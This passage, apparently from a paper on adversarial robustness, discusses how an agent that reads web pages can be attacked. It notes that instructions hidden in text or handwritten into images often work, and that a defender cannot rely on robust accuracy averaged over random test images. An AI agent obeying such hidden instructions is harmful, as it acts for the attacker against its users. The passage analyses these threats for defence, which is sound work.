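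The attacker may also have an easier method, as with the stop sign. An agent that reads a web page processes its text as well as its pictures, and Rando and colleagues note that handwritten instructions hidden in such material often work. If the attacker can use only pictures, a small l_p budget becomes a more reasonable limit. But the attacker can still choose among many pictures and needs only one that works, so the defender cannot rely on robust accuracy averaged over random test images.
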